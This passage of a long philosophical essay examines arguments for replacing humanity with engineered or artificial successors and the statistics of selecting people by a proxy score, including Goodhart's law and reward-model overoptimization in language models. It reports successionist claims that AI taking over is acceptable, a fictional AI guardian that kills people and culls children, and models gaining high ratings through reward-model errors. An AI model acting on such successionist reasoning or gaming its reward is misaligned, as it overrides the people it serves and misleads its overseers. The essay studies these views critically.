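Some utilitarians deny that they think of people in this way. In *Value Receptacles*, Richard Yetter Chappell proposes that death is bad partly because it cuts short a person's plans and projects, in addition to preventing happiness. If each islander's thwarted plans counted for another 50 years, the killing would lose 450 years and gain only 420. He also argues that a good utilitarian values each person's happiness separately. Someone with enough antidote for only one of two poisoned strangers should feel torn, whereas nobody feels torn between a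 twenty-dollar bill and two tens. This seems right about how a utilitarian should feel, but it does not protect the islanders. A machine that felt torn about every one of them could still kill them if the total gain were high enough, and it would still be treating them as interchangeable when it made that decision.

Peter Singer argued that self-conscious people are not replaceable because they want to go on living, and a new birth cannot make up for frustrating that wish. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart asked why satisfying the newcomer's wishes could not make up for it. Singer answered that a new wish is like a debt, and satisfying it only brings the account back to zero, which is why people do not make themselves thirsty just because there is plenty of water.

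Jeff McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, thinks this answer implies that having children is wrong, because if satisfying a wish only cancels a debt, no life could be worth starting on account of the wishes in it. Singer avoids that conclusion by adding that things like pleasure and love are good whether or not anybody wanted them beforehand. But if those goods can outweigh the frustrations in a new child's life, they can also outweigh a living person's wish to survive.

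McMahan himself thinks that benefiting someone who exists matters much more than creating someone who would enjoy the same benefit. He compares saving a 20-year-old, who will then live to 80, with creating a person who will live to 60. Each choice adds 60 years of good life, but he finds it hard to believe that the reasons for the two are equally strong. The comparison also shows why the choice between embryos gives Mother's defender little support, since nobody in that choice loses a life already under way.

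Giving extra weight to the living still does not protect them if there are enough newcomers. If the islanders' years counted ten times over, their total would be 2,000 and the six newcomers' only 420, but thirty newcomers would total 2,100. McMahan concludes that persons are safe only if there is a moral constraint against killing the innocent that a higher total does not by itself override. He doubts that any constraint is absolute, so he allows that replacing a person might be permissible in some extreme case, but he thinks such a case would never arise in practice.

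McMahan accepts that a fetus or newborn with an incurable condition, facing a short life of poor quality, may be replaceable, because it has only a weak psychological connection to its own future. A seven-year-old is well past that stage. On his view, Mother wronged the second child, and everyone Mother killed outside the bunker, however well the later children live.

### Engineered descendants

The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in a passage that Knutsson translates, thinks it is good that people already die and make room for others, because new generations see the world with fresh eyes and enjoy it more than the old and tired. If people could have successors who were wiser, more peaceful, hungrier for life and better at surviving threats to their existence, he thinks people should clearly make way for them. He guesses that the change would begin with genetically improved beings.

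Replacement by engineered humans is the least alarming kind. It requires no killing, since each generation could grow old among its improved children. It also avoids the main doubt about machines, which is whether they would have experiences, because engineered humans would have the kind of brain already known to produce them. Someone who accepts that parents may choose the embryo with the best prospects has accepted the first step, and may find it hard to say which later step would be wrong.

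However, Tännsjö describes the successors one would hope for, and whoever engineers them might want something else. In *AI 2027*, for example, the engineered descendants are creatures that approve of everything. His argument supports replacement only if those who carry it out want the successors to live well for their own sake and can bring that about.

Improving human beings also has practical limits. Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), points out that human bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair. Most traits come from complicated interactions between genes and environment, so removing one flaw may cause a worse problem elsewhere. Even perfected humans would need a great deal of food and space. Shiller therefore thinks starting from scratch with artificial minds would be easier.

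### Mind children

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave artificial successors their best-known name in *Mind Children* (1988). He saw intelligent machines as the offspring of human culture, and expected people to benefit from their work for a while and then fade away like elderly parents. In *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), Ruby Thelot counts Moravec and Ray Kurzweil among the forerunners of today's techno-utopians. Moravec's case owes some of its appeal to the family metaphor. Parents accept that their children will outlive them partly because they know what it is like to be a child, but nobody knows whether these machines would have any experiences at all.

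Shiller argues that humanity should arrange its own extinction once it can create artificial creatures that would live better lives than people do. He assumes that people will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including the capacity for love and joy, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out cruelty, irrational desires and the decline that comes with age. Most people agree that it is wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves, even though the choice will change who is born. Shiller can find no good reason to accept this but reject the corresponding claim that we should make future generations much better off when the sacrifice to ourselves is small. Since the Earth's resources are limited, he thinks they should go to the artificial creatures, who could use them to live better lives.

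He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says that stepping aside would be the "good and decent" thing for the species to do, but not that people who went on having children would be doing wrong.

The weak point is the claim that people would lose little. For many, giving up children and grandchildren would be one of the largest sacrifices they could make. The plan is also unstable if it is voluntary. If 99 per cent of people accepted Shiller's argument and had no children, while the remaining 1 per cent grew by 1 per cent a year, humanity would be back to its old size in about 460 years. Extinction by consent would need almost everyone to agree in every generation. Otherwise, supporters would have to give up the plan or use the pressure that Shiller rejects.

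*Successionism* is the view that it can be acceptable or good for artificial minds to replace humanity, and some people who build AI now support it. *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) recounts that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. In September 2025 the market researcher Dan Faggella held a symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that AI should be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

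The most prominent successionist is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI systems by reward. He argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable, and he encouraged people to feel proud of it. He ranked the arrival of designed minds alongside the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life.

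Sutton's first premise resembles the one that led Bostrom to consider coordinating the whole world, but in *The future of AI*, a talk he gave in February, Sutton (2026) warned against centralised control based on fear and called for decentralised cooperation. Sutton's argument for succession does not show that the outcome would be good, and he admits that it might turn out badly. Patel objected that the next generation of humans might be Nazis, and that their being human would not make anyone comfortable about handing them power. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over who holds power now, and that humanity's record is poor. His answer is a reason to want change, but it does not help anyone decide which change to choose.

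He also told Patel that change should be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with another remark, which Yudkowsky and Soares quote in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another part of their book's online supplement. In that remark, Sutton imagines AI systems that take over and kill everyone, and asks whether that would be "so bad".

*The Memetics of AI Successionism* explains the appeal of such views without examining whether they are true. It argues that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, so ideas that present replacement as heroic or inevitable will spread because they relieve the pain. This may well be right, but Shiller explains opposition to replacement in a similar way, saying that creatures attached to their own existence will find reasons to continue it.

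Far more people in the industry seem to expect a milder change, in which humans survive but no longer run things. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture that Dean Ball of OpenAI gave at Harvard in the autumn of 2026, describes how competition could push owners and managers to give up control. Ball does not welcome the prospect. Critics have begun to call acceptance of this outcome "handoverism". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz says every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. A handover might leave everyone alive and rich, so objections mostly concern domination.

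### Keeping what is already here

Shiller thinks attachment to humanity is a bias like favouring one's own sex or race. The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought a bias towards existing things could be rational. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) argued for keeping what is valuable even when something more valuable could replace it. Chappell's blog, Philosophy, et cetera (2008), quotes him as saying that such conservatives "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". Someone who cheerfully destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one has treated it as a vessel for beauty, and Cohen thought people were not mere vessels either.

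Chappell was unconvinced. He accepted that people would not swap their families for strangers they would get on with even better, but he took this to show that love distorts our preferences, in a fortunate way. Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, has more sympathy for Cohen but thinks the principle is too broad. Nobody has a reason to hold on to a pleasant sensation when a better one is available, or to preserve a chalk drawing on a footpath forever. Nebel proposes that if something is worth caring about for its own sake, we should preserve it when continuing to exist is good *for it*. A possible replacement has no matching claim, because a person who never exists is not worse off for it.

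Nebel's version strongly protects living people. Its implications for a peaceful extinction in which everyone dies of old age are less clear, since no individual's life would be cut short. An objection to such an extinction would have to be that it is bad for humanity itself. Nebel is inclined to think that things like ecosystems and friendships can fare well or badly, but does not insist on it.

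Other philosophers explain the same intuition differently. Travis Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, relies on the pain of losing what one is attached to. That gives people now alive a powerful reason against replacement, but the reason would disappear if a machine guardian raised a generation without that attachment. Reuben Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that consequentialists can treat a thing's history as part of its value. A new species could not copy humanity's history, though enough value of other kinds might still outweigh it.

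Cohen's principle does not depend on what anyone feels, so a guardian could not remove it by educating people differently. But the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that reprints his essay, describes the bias as not absolute. It counts against replacing humanity with slightly happier beings. Cohen's principle does not specify how strong the bias is, so it leaves open whether the bias would also count decisively against replacement by beings with the near-perfect lives that Shiller imagines.

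### Whether anyone would be there

Most of the people in this dispute agree that a mind does not have to be biological to matter. Bostrom thinks it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon. He describes an uninhabited society, a rich economy with no conscious beings, where the disaster would be that even the machines were not conscious. Intelligence and complexity would not make up for the lack of consciousness. Companies and nation states are more complex than any person, but most people value them only for what they do for human beings, and dissolve them without guilt when they do nothing for anyone.

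Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would be readier to accept a successor that, besides being conscious, was made up of distinct individuals and had art, philosophy and curiosity for its own sake. He doubts that intelligence automatically brings these traits, since human music, for example, may be a by-product of how the brain happens to work. To test his view, he imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. The aliens may be wiser and more advanced than people, but he thinks even Page would want humanity to win. He considers beings that come to kill less superior than they suppose, and he would be most willing to give way to an AI that did not want to replace people by force.

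Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the successionists more than their book's title suggests. In the online supplement they say that they care about the welfare of minds in general, that humanity should build superintelligence someday, and that a future locked into this century's values would be dystopian. But they deny that a rushed AI would carry on anything of value. They argue that it might not be conscious, and that if it were, it would probably not want to fill the universe with other flourishing minds. Most possible minds, they say, would use up the resources that different kinds of beings might have lived on. Soares illustrates this with a parable in which an AI covers the galaxies with endlessly varied puppet shows that nobody watches, because its training gave it a drive that vaguely human-shaped performances happen to satisfy.

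Yudkowsky and Soares disagree with Shiller less than they appear to. His thesis applies only once people can design creatures whose lives are much better than their own, and he assumes that people will be able to choose those creatures' traits. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anybody can choose such traits with current methods, and the two claims could both be true. Their main disagreement is with people who would welcome whatever mind won the competition, as Page apparently would.

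A successionist therefore has to show that the successors would be conscious, that their lives would be good, and that people could establish both before the change became irreversible. Shiller concedes that it is very reasonable to doubt whether anyone could ever know that a machine was conscious, but he thinks opponents who rely on this doubt alone are in a precarious position, because better theories of the mind might remove it. A more lasting objection would have to identify something in humanity that a successor could not have. Shiller can think only of naturalness, which he dismisses as an arbitrary thing to prize. Cohen's work suggests a better candidate, the fact that humanity already exists.

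The new minds may not need to replace people. John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* argues that artificial descendants could give human lives more meaning, partly because something like human life would continue after we die. That is a reason to create them, but not to replace humans. Shiller argues for replacement on the grounds that the Earth cannot support both populations well, but Tännsjö pictures his blissful robots scattered across the night sky. If they can live around other stars, then by Christiano's estimate, leaving the Earth to humans would deprive them of perhaps a billionth of their resources or less. Waiting would also lose little, since a century spent learning whether machines are conscious is a ten-thousandth of a million-year future. A strict total utilitarian would still want the Earth as well, for the same reason that the AI in the symmetry argument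 kept exchanging its humans for better ones.

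## What selection by a measured score does to a population

Most arguments for choosing or replacing people assume that whoever does it can tell which people, or which successors, would be better. Shiller imagines designers who know how to leave out cruelty, and Mother's defence works only if the children in the vault are better than the people it killed. In practice a guardian would have to rely on a score. Statisticians and animal breeders have long studied the effects of selecting by a score, many of which follow from arithmetic.

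### Choosing the best scorer

Suppose a guardian examines *n* children and picks the one with the highest score. Suppose also that scores and true goodness both follow the normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the guardian counts both in standard deviations from the average. About two thirds of children then lie within one standard deviation of the average. The *correlation* r between score and goodness is 1 if the exam is perfect and 0 if the score says nothing about goodness. On average, the chosen child's goodness exceeds the average child's by

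gain = r × m(n)

where m(n) is the score that the best of *n* children can expect. The formula works because a child's goodness is on average r times her score. If r is 0.5, children who score two standard deviations above average are, on average, one standard deviation above average in goodness.

The mathematician John D. Cook gives an exact expression for m(n) in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For the top scorer it reduces to

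m(n) = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the chance that a random child scores below x. The integral runs over every score the winner might have, and weights each by the chance that one child gets it while the other n − 1 do worse. The result is 1.54 for ten children, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. It grows very slowly. Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, puts the best of ten billion at only about 6.4.

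With r = 0.5 and a hundred children, the average gain is 0.5 × 2.51, or 1.25 standard deviations. A child at that level is better than about 89 per cent of children. If the guardian could see goodness directly, the average gain would be 2.51 standard deviations, twice as much. About 8 per cent of the children chosen by exam would be worse than the average child.

As in the earlier example of cautious and bold children, selecting by the exam also changes traits that nobody scored. Suppose obedient children do better on it, and independence of mind correlates with the score at −0.3. The winner will then be 0.75 standard deviations (0.3 × 2.51) below average in independence, or less independent than about 77 per cent of children. If independence matters as much as goodness, the choice is still worthwhile, since it gains 1.25 standard deviations of goodness and loses 0.75 of independence. But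 if independence matters twice as much, the choice does slightly more harm than good, and examining more children makes the result worse, because the gain and the loss grow in the same proportion.

Mother in *I Am Mother* selects from very few children. Three places in the rack of female embryos are empty, and the best of three children scores on average only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5 between the score and the trait, the expected gain in the trait is 0.42 standard deviations. If Daughter is unusually good, her upbringing is probably the main reason.

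### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Goodhart's law* is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, which differ considerably in how much damage they do.

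A *regressional* effect occurs because anyone who selects for a score also selects for the errors in it. In the exam with r = 0.5, error accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores, so it also accounts for about three quarters of the winner's lead. This happens with any inexact measure, but it is fairly harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents that are part of the world they reason about, recommends that the selector "just use Bayes", which here means discounting the score by its known unreliability. A guardian that did so would expect a gain of 1.25 instead of 2.51, but would still pick the same child, who remains the best choice.

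She is probably not the best child, however. Gwern calculates that among a hundred candidates, the correlation would have to be about 0.91 for the top scorer to have an even chance of being the best. Gwern thinks this matters little for exams, because the winner's average quality keeps rising with the number of candidates even as the chance of picking the best one shrinks.

*Extremal* effects are worse. They occur when selection reaches scores so unusual that the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds. Height helps basketball players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. Suppose that calm children are kinder up to a point, after which they stop minding when others get hurt. If goodness equals c − c²/4, where c is calmness in standard deviations, the two correlate at 0.94 among ordinary children, so a test of calmness would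 look almost perfect. But goodness peaks at c = 2, and a child with c above about 4.2 is worse than the average child. Only about one child in 90,000 is that calm. A guardian that tested a few thousand children would probably never notice the problem, but one that bred or engineered children for calmness would push them past the peak.

*Causal* effects come from acting on the score itself. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in taking tests, which raises their marks on two different tests and makes each a poorer guide to the other. This danger is greater for a guardian that controls upbringing, because it sets the lessons as well as the exam. *Adversarial* effects come from other people who respond to the measure for their own reasons. In a well-known story, perhaps untrue, the British authorities in India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began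 to breed them. A child who knew what had happened to the one who scored 58 per cent would have a strong reason to learn how to seem good to the examiner, whatever she was really like.

### Rare but enormous errors

Even if nobody cheats, the formula can fail when a few exam scores contain very large errors. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a given value falls more slowly than any exponential curve as that value grows. Returns on shares are heavy-tailed, so one day's loss can exceed a year of ordinary gains. The bell curve, by contrast, has light tails.

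*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how heavy-tailed errors affect selection in a common method of training language models. A second model, called a reward model, predicts how people would rate an answer, and the language model is trained to get high predicted ratings. Developers usually penalise the language model for straying too far from its original behaviour, hoping to limit the harm from errors in the ratings. The paper proves that if these errors are heavy-tailed, a language model can get an arbitrarily high rating with almost no penalty while being no more useful than it was before training.

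They proved a similar result for plain selection, which is closer to the guardian's exam. In their model, a candidate's score is her true value plus an error, and the selector accepts only candidates who score above some threshold. If the error is independent of the value and light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving the accepted candidates. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, their average value falls back to that of the whole population as the threshold rises. A candidate can pass a very high threshold by being extraordinarily good or by having an extraordinary error in her favour, and in the heavy-tailed case such errors are so much more common that nearly everyone who passes has one.

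As a simplified case, suppose that for one child in a thousand, regardless of her goodness, a fault replaces the exam score with a random enormous number. Whenever at least one such fault occurs, the child the guardian picks will on average be no better than one chosen at random.

| Children examined | Gain with a sound exam (r = 0.5) | Gain when one score in 1,000 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
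| 100 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | about 0 |

A trial with a hundred children would give good results, and the guardian might well conclude that it should examine more of them.

Light tails are not enough to prevent this, because the error may depend on the value. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for anyone more than one standard deviation from the mean. For everyone else it is right on average, but its errors have a standard deviation of two. When the threshold is high, nearly everyone who passes is near the mean and has a score that is too high by chance, so hard selection again gains nothing.

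El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, score and goal correlate negatively among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows errors and goal to depend on each other. When both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation among top scorers fades to zero as selection gets stricter, but their average quality still rises. This is the benign case of the title. In another example, the candidates with the least of the desired quality get the largest errors, and stricter selection brings that quality closer to its minimum. An exam in goodness could easily have errors of this kind, since a child who is skilled at deceiving examiners scores much higher than she should, and her deceit makes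 her less good.

There is less evidence on which case is typical. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 written by a language model, and the ratings looked mostly light-tailed. Yet Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), that raising a learned rating eventually lowers the real quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent.

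### How fast a population would change

So far the guardian has only picked one child. To change a population it has to affect the next generation, and breeders predict the result with the *breeder's equation*:

R = h² × S

Here S, the *selection differential*, is how far the chosen parents' average score exceeds their generation's average, and R is how far their children's average exceeds that same generation's average. The *heritability* h² is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences that parents pass on additively. If the guardian lets only the top tenth of scorers have children, S is about 1.75 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.4, the next generation scores 0.70 standard deviations higher on average. The children don't inherit the rest of their parents' advantage, which came from luck and circumstances.

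The effect on goodness depends on how far the same genes influence both goodness and the score. If goodness is as heritable as the score and the genetic correlation between them is 0.5, goodness rises by 0.35 standard deviations per generation. If independence is equally heritable and its genetic correlation with the score is −0.3, independence falls by 0.21. If the heritabilities and correlations stayed the same, ten generations would raise goodness by 3.5 standard deviations and lower independence by 2.1. They would not stay the same, however, because selection uses up genetic variation.

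Breeding people is slow and would be conspicuous. Ten human generations take about 270 years, and if only a tenth of adults had children, each couple would need twenty to keep the population from shrinking. A guardian with artificial wombs would not need couples to have so many children, but it would still have to wait for each generation to grow up, unless it could obtain eggs and sperm sooner.

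Choosing among embryos does not require stopping anyone from having children. The proxy formula still applies, but the genetic variance among one couple's embryos is about half that of the population, according to The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. The relevant correlation is between a genetic score and the trait among siblings. Editing genes directly could in principle be much faster, because it would not depend on which variants the parents carried. But Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that screens embryos, expects that editing many genes at once "may be quite a few years away", according to SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos*.

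### Muir's hens

The best-known demonstration that the choice of score matters comes from poultry. Hens caged together peck one another, often fatally, so a hen may lay many eggs partly because she bullies the others. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began breeding White Leghorns by housing hens with the same father together and keeping or rejecting each family as a group. *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (Muir, 1996) reports that annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review of such work, the families lived in cages of nine, and their final mortality was about the same as that of unselected hens caged alone.

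Muir's 1996 paper compares a group-selected line with an unselected one and has no individually selected line. Popular accounts usually describe a neater experiment. In Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection*, for example, Muir breeds from the most productive hen in each cage in one line and from the most productive cages in another. The nearest real comparison is with commercial birds. Craig and Muir (1996), a companion paper, observed the behaviour of a commercial strain, an unselected stock and the group-selected birds, all with their beaks intact, in cages of one hen and of twelve. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s*, Muir says that about 30 weeks after he caged birds of both kinds, 40 per cent of the commercial birds had died, compared with 4 per cent of his own. A report that the blog Terrierman quotes in *Gentler Chickens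 Means More Eggs* (2009) gives mortality as 20 per cent in the gentler line, 54 per cent in the unselected line and 89 per cent in the commercial one, and says that the gentler birds also laid more eggs. The commercial birds had different ancestors, so the gap between them and the group-selected birds does not measure the effect of individual selection alone.

An experiment with Japanese quail gives a cleaner comparison. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, a paper about rabbits, describes how breeders selected two lines of quail for weight at six weeks while restricting their food. In one line they counted only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and in the other they also counted its effect on the weight of its companions. After 23 cycles, about six generations, the second line was gaining 0.52 grams per hatch. The first line had gained nothing,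 and its deaths had risen by 0.32 per hatch. Both figures are only about twice their margins of error, though a later experiment with the same quail confirmed the result. Selecting only for a bird's own growth had favoured birds that grew at the expense of the others.

Some narrow scores do not cause this kind of harm. In *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production*, researchers in Egypt bred 2,880 hens over four generations using records from only the first 90 days of laying. They kept about 15 per cent of the females and 10 per cent of the males. Fewer than 5 per cent of birds died per generation, and the selected lines did no worse than the control. A short record seems to be a decent proxy for a longer one, at least for a few generations. The harm in the quail came from a score that ignored each bird's effect on the others.

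Mother's exam has that flaw. Daughter takes it alone, and nobody asks how other people fare in her company. If Mother wanted ethical people, Muir's results suggest that it should have raised children in groups and scored the groups. But group selection works best under conditions that would be grim for human beings. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, which reports one of Muir's later quail experiments, lists them: the groups are small and closely related, they rarely exchange members, and survivors of a failed group may not breed. Biologists doubt that such conditions are common in nature, but a guardian could impose them.

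Group scores are also proxies for the traits a selector wants. Muir's hens became better at living in a crowded cage, and an animal-rights activist complained to The Christian Science Monitor that people should have been working on more humane housing instead. The Committee in Forster's "The Machine Stops" likewise breeds people to suit their rooms instead of changing the rooms to suit people. A guardian that rewarded groups for low levels of conflict might get kind people or people who put up with anything.

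### The Russian foxes

Selection can also change traits that nobody scored, as in the standard example of Dmitri Belyaev's foxes. In 1959 Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, set out to repeat the domestication of the dog. His team tested young silver foxes from fur farms for friendliness toward humans and bred the tamest. *The domestication of the larynx* reports that within six generations some of the foxes wagged their tails, and some had white spots, floppy ears or curly tails, although nobody had selected for these traits. By the 42nd generation such dog-like traits were widespread. The tame foxes also had much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, according to *Being a Dog*, a review of research on domestication. If selection for one trait reliably changes many others, a guardian that bred people for calm or obedience could also change them in many ways it did not anticipate.

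Lord and colleagues disputed this reading in 2020. Belyaev's foxes descended from animals that fur farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had bred for decades, so they were not wild. *Fear and Foxes*, a teaching guide from the same year, notes that these animals had beautiful fur and could reproduce in captivity, and calls the evidence for a general "domestication syndrome" problematic. Some of the changes may therefore have been present, or already developing, before Belyaev began.

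A comparison of fox skulls supports this. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* measured wild foxes, farmed foxes that nobody had selected for tameness, and Belyaev's tame foxes. The farmed and tame skulls were more like each other than like the wild ones, though the samples were small and the researchers call the work preliminary. *The taming of the neural crest* finds the full set of domestication traits only in dogs, a somewhat similar set in foxes, and just a few of the traits in most domesticated mammals. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) offers a rival explanation for the shared traits.

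The critique does not undermine the main result, that tameness responded quickly to selection, but it does weaken the claim that tameness brings floppy ears with it. A guardian selecting people by a score would probably change unscored traits too, since genes usually affect more than one trait. But the fox experiment does not show that these changes follow a predictable pattern, and a guardian with only Belyaev's records could easily misjudge which changes its own choices had caused. Six generations would also take about 160 years in people, compared with as little as six years in foxes.

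### Polygenic scores for embryos

Embryo selection is the only method in this section that people now choose to use on human beings, and companies sell it for some of the traits a guardian might want. A 2019 study in *Cell* by Karavani and colleagues estimated that choosing among embryos by the polygenic scores then available for intelligence would raise a child's IQ by about 2.5 points with five viable embryos, the typical number in a round of fertility treatment, and by about 3 points with ten. These gains are small compared with IQ's standard deviation of 15 points.

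In September 2026 the company Nucleus Genomics announced much larger figures. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports a gap of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos, according to the company. But parents who do not use the score would on average get an average embryo, so the benefit of using it is half the gap, about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five.

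The proxy formula reproduces these figures. Nucleus says that its score accounts for about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, a correlation of about 0.44. If the variance between siblings is half that of the population, their standard deviation is 10.6 points, and the expected gain from the best of ten embryos is 0.44 × 1.54 × 10.6, or about 7 points. By the same calculation, the 2019 gains correspond to a score that accounted for only about 4 per cent. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used data from 2016 and 2017 to put the limit for scores based on common genetic variants at about 9 points from the best of ten, so better scores of this type may not add much. The gain also grows slowly with the number of embryos, and the Nucleus score would yield about 12 points with a hundred and about 15 with a thousand.

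The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the company's correlation. Nucleus tested how well the score predicted results on a test of verbal and numerical reasoning, using about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Testing on siblings is the right method because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, early scores partly picked up genes that were common in well-off families. Those genes predict success across the population but do not help anyone choose between two embryos of the same parents. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* adds that many existing scores still reflect where and how people live, and work poorly for people without European ancestry. A guardian that selected on such a score would partly be selecting for the social position of people's grandparents,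 which is an early stage of Goodhart's law.

Outsiders are sceptical. A week before the launch, the American advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying it could accurately identify the embryo that would become the smartest, and the company said it would appeal. In December 2025, the ethics and practice committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine had concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, points out that most of the evidence comes from modelling rather than from children, partly because the first children born after screening are still very young. The market is growing anyway. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that Herasight screens for height, longevity and IQ. In December 2026, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*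 reported that Nucleus screens for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts traits.

If every couple chose the best of ten embryos in every generation and the Nucleus figure held, average IQ would rise by about 26 points in a century. With the 2019 scores it would rise by about 11. Herasight considers producing eggs from other cells a priority because it would give parents many more embryos to choose from. If a laboratory could also derive eggs and sperm from embryos, it could breed embryos with one another without waiting for anyone to grow up. If each round took six months and gained 7 points, ten rounds would take five years and gain about 70 points, or nearly five standard deviations, a level that only about one person in a million reaches now. By then the score would be applied to people unlike anyone in the data used to build it, which is where extremal effects occur.

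### A more capable selector

A superintelligent guardian could watch children for years, in groups as well as alone, instead of relying on a twenty-minute reasoning test or a camera and a rowing machine. It could also combine many measures, which Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest as a remedy for Goodhart's law. If ten exams each correlate with goodness at 0.5 and make independent errors, their average score correlates at 0.88, and the expected gain from choosing the top scorer of a hundred children rises from 1.25 to 2.20 standard deviations. But if a third of the error variance is common to all the exams because the same mind designed them, adding more exams cannot raise the correlation above 0.71.

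The guardian could also select less strictly, for example by choosing at random among the top tenth of scorers instead of always taking the best. With the original exam, the gain would be 0.88 rather than 1.25. But in the example with rare errors, only about 1 per cent of those chosen would have a faulty score, whereas the best of 10,000 would nearly always have one. A guardian that enforced only a minimum score would change even less. Excluding the worst-scoring 2 per cent would raise average goodness by about 0.02 standard deviations and lower independence by less than that. Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, found a similar contrast in models of disease risk, where avoiding only the highest-risk embryos achieved little and choosing the lowest-risk one achieved much more. A cautious defender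 of guardians who wants only a minimum can argue that it would do little harm through Goodhart effects, though this is because it would have little effect of any kind.

The slow growth of human beings would be harder to get around. Even if a guardian could design embryos quickly, it would have to wait about twenty years to see what kind of adults they became. Waiting would give up most of the speed that engineering offers, but if it didn't wait, the guardian would be relying on predictions outside the range where they had been tested. A good enough theory of human development might make both the waiting and the exams unnecessary, but nobody knows whether such a theory is possible.

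Better measurement would not help if the criterion were wrong, as with the AI that loved symmetry. Suppose the guardian measures its criterion perfectly, and the criterion correlates at 0.5 with what people would have wanted it to pursue. Then r is still 0.5, the gain from a hundred children is still 1.25, and independence still falls by 0.75 if it correlates with the criterion at −0.3. The guardian would find no errors in its scores to alert it to the problem. It might revise the criterion if it wanted to get the goal right and noticed what was disappearing. Muir could tell that his first hens were a failure by counting the dead ones each year, and egg production also indicated failure. A guardian trying to produce better human beings would need a measure that was as easy to count and as hard for the guardian to influence.

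## Whether a machine could raise a child well

Selection works slowly, and a guardian that starts with a single child, as Mother does in *I Am Mother*, relies almost entirely on upbringing. No machine has yet raised a child from birth. The closest real proposal comes from people who want to settle planets around other stars, and their critics have asked what such children would be owed.

### Embryos without parents

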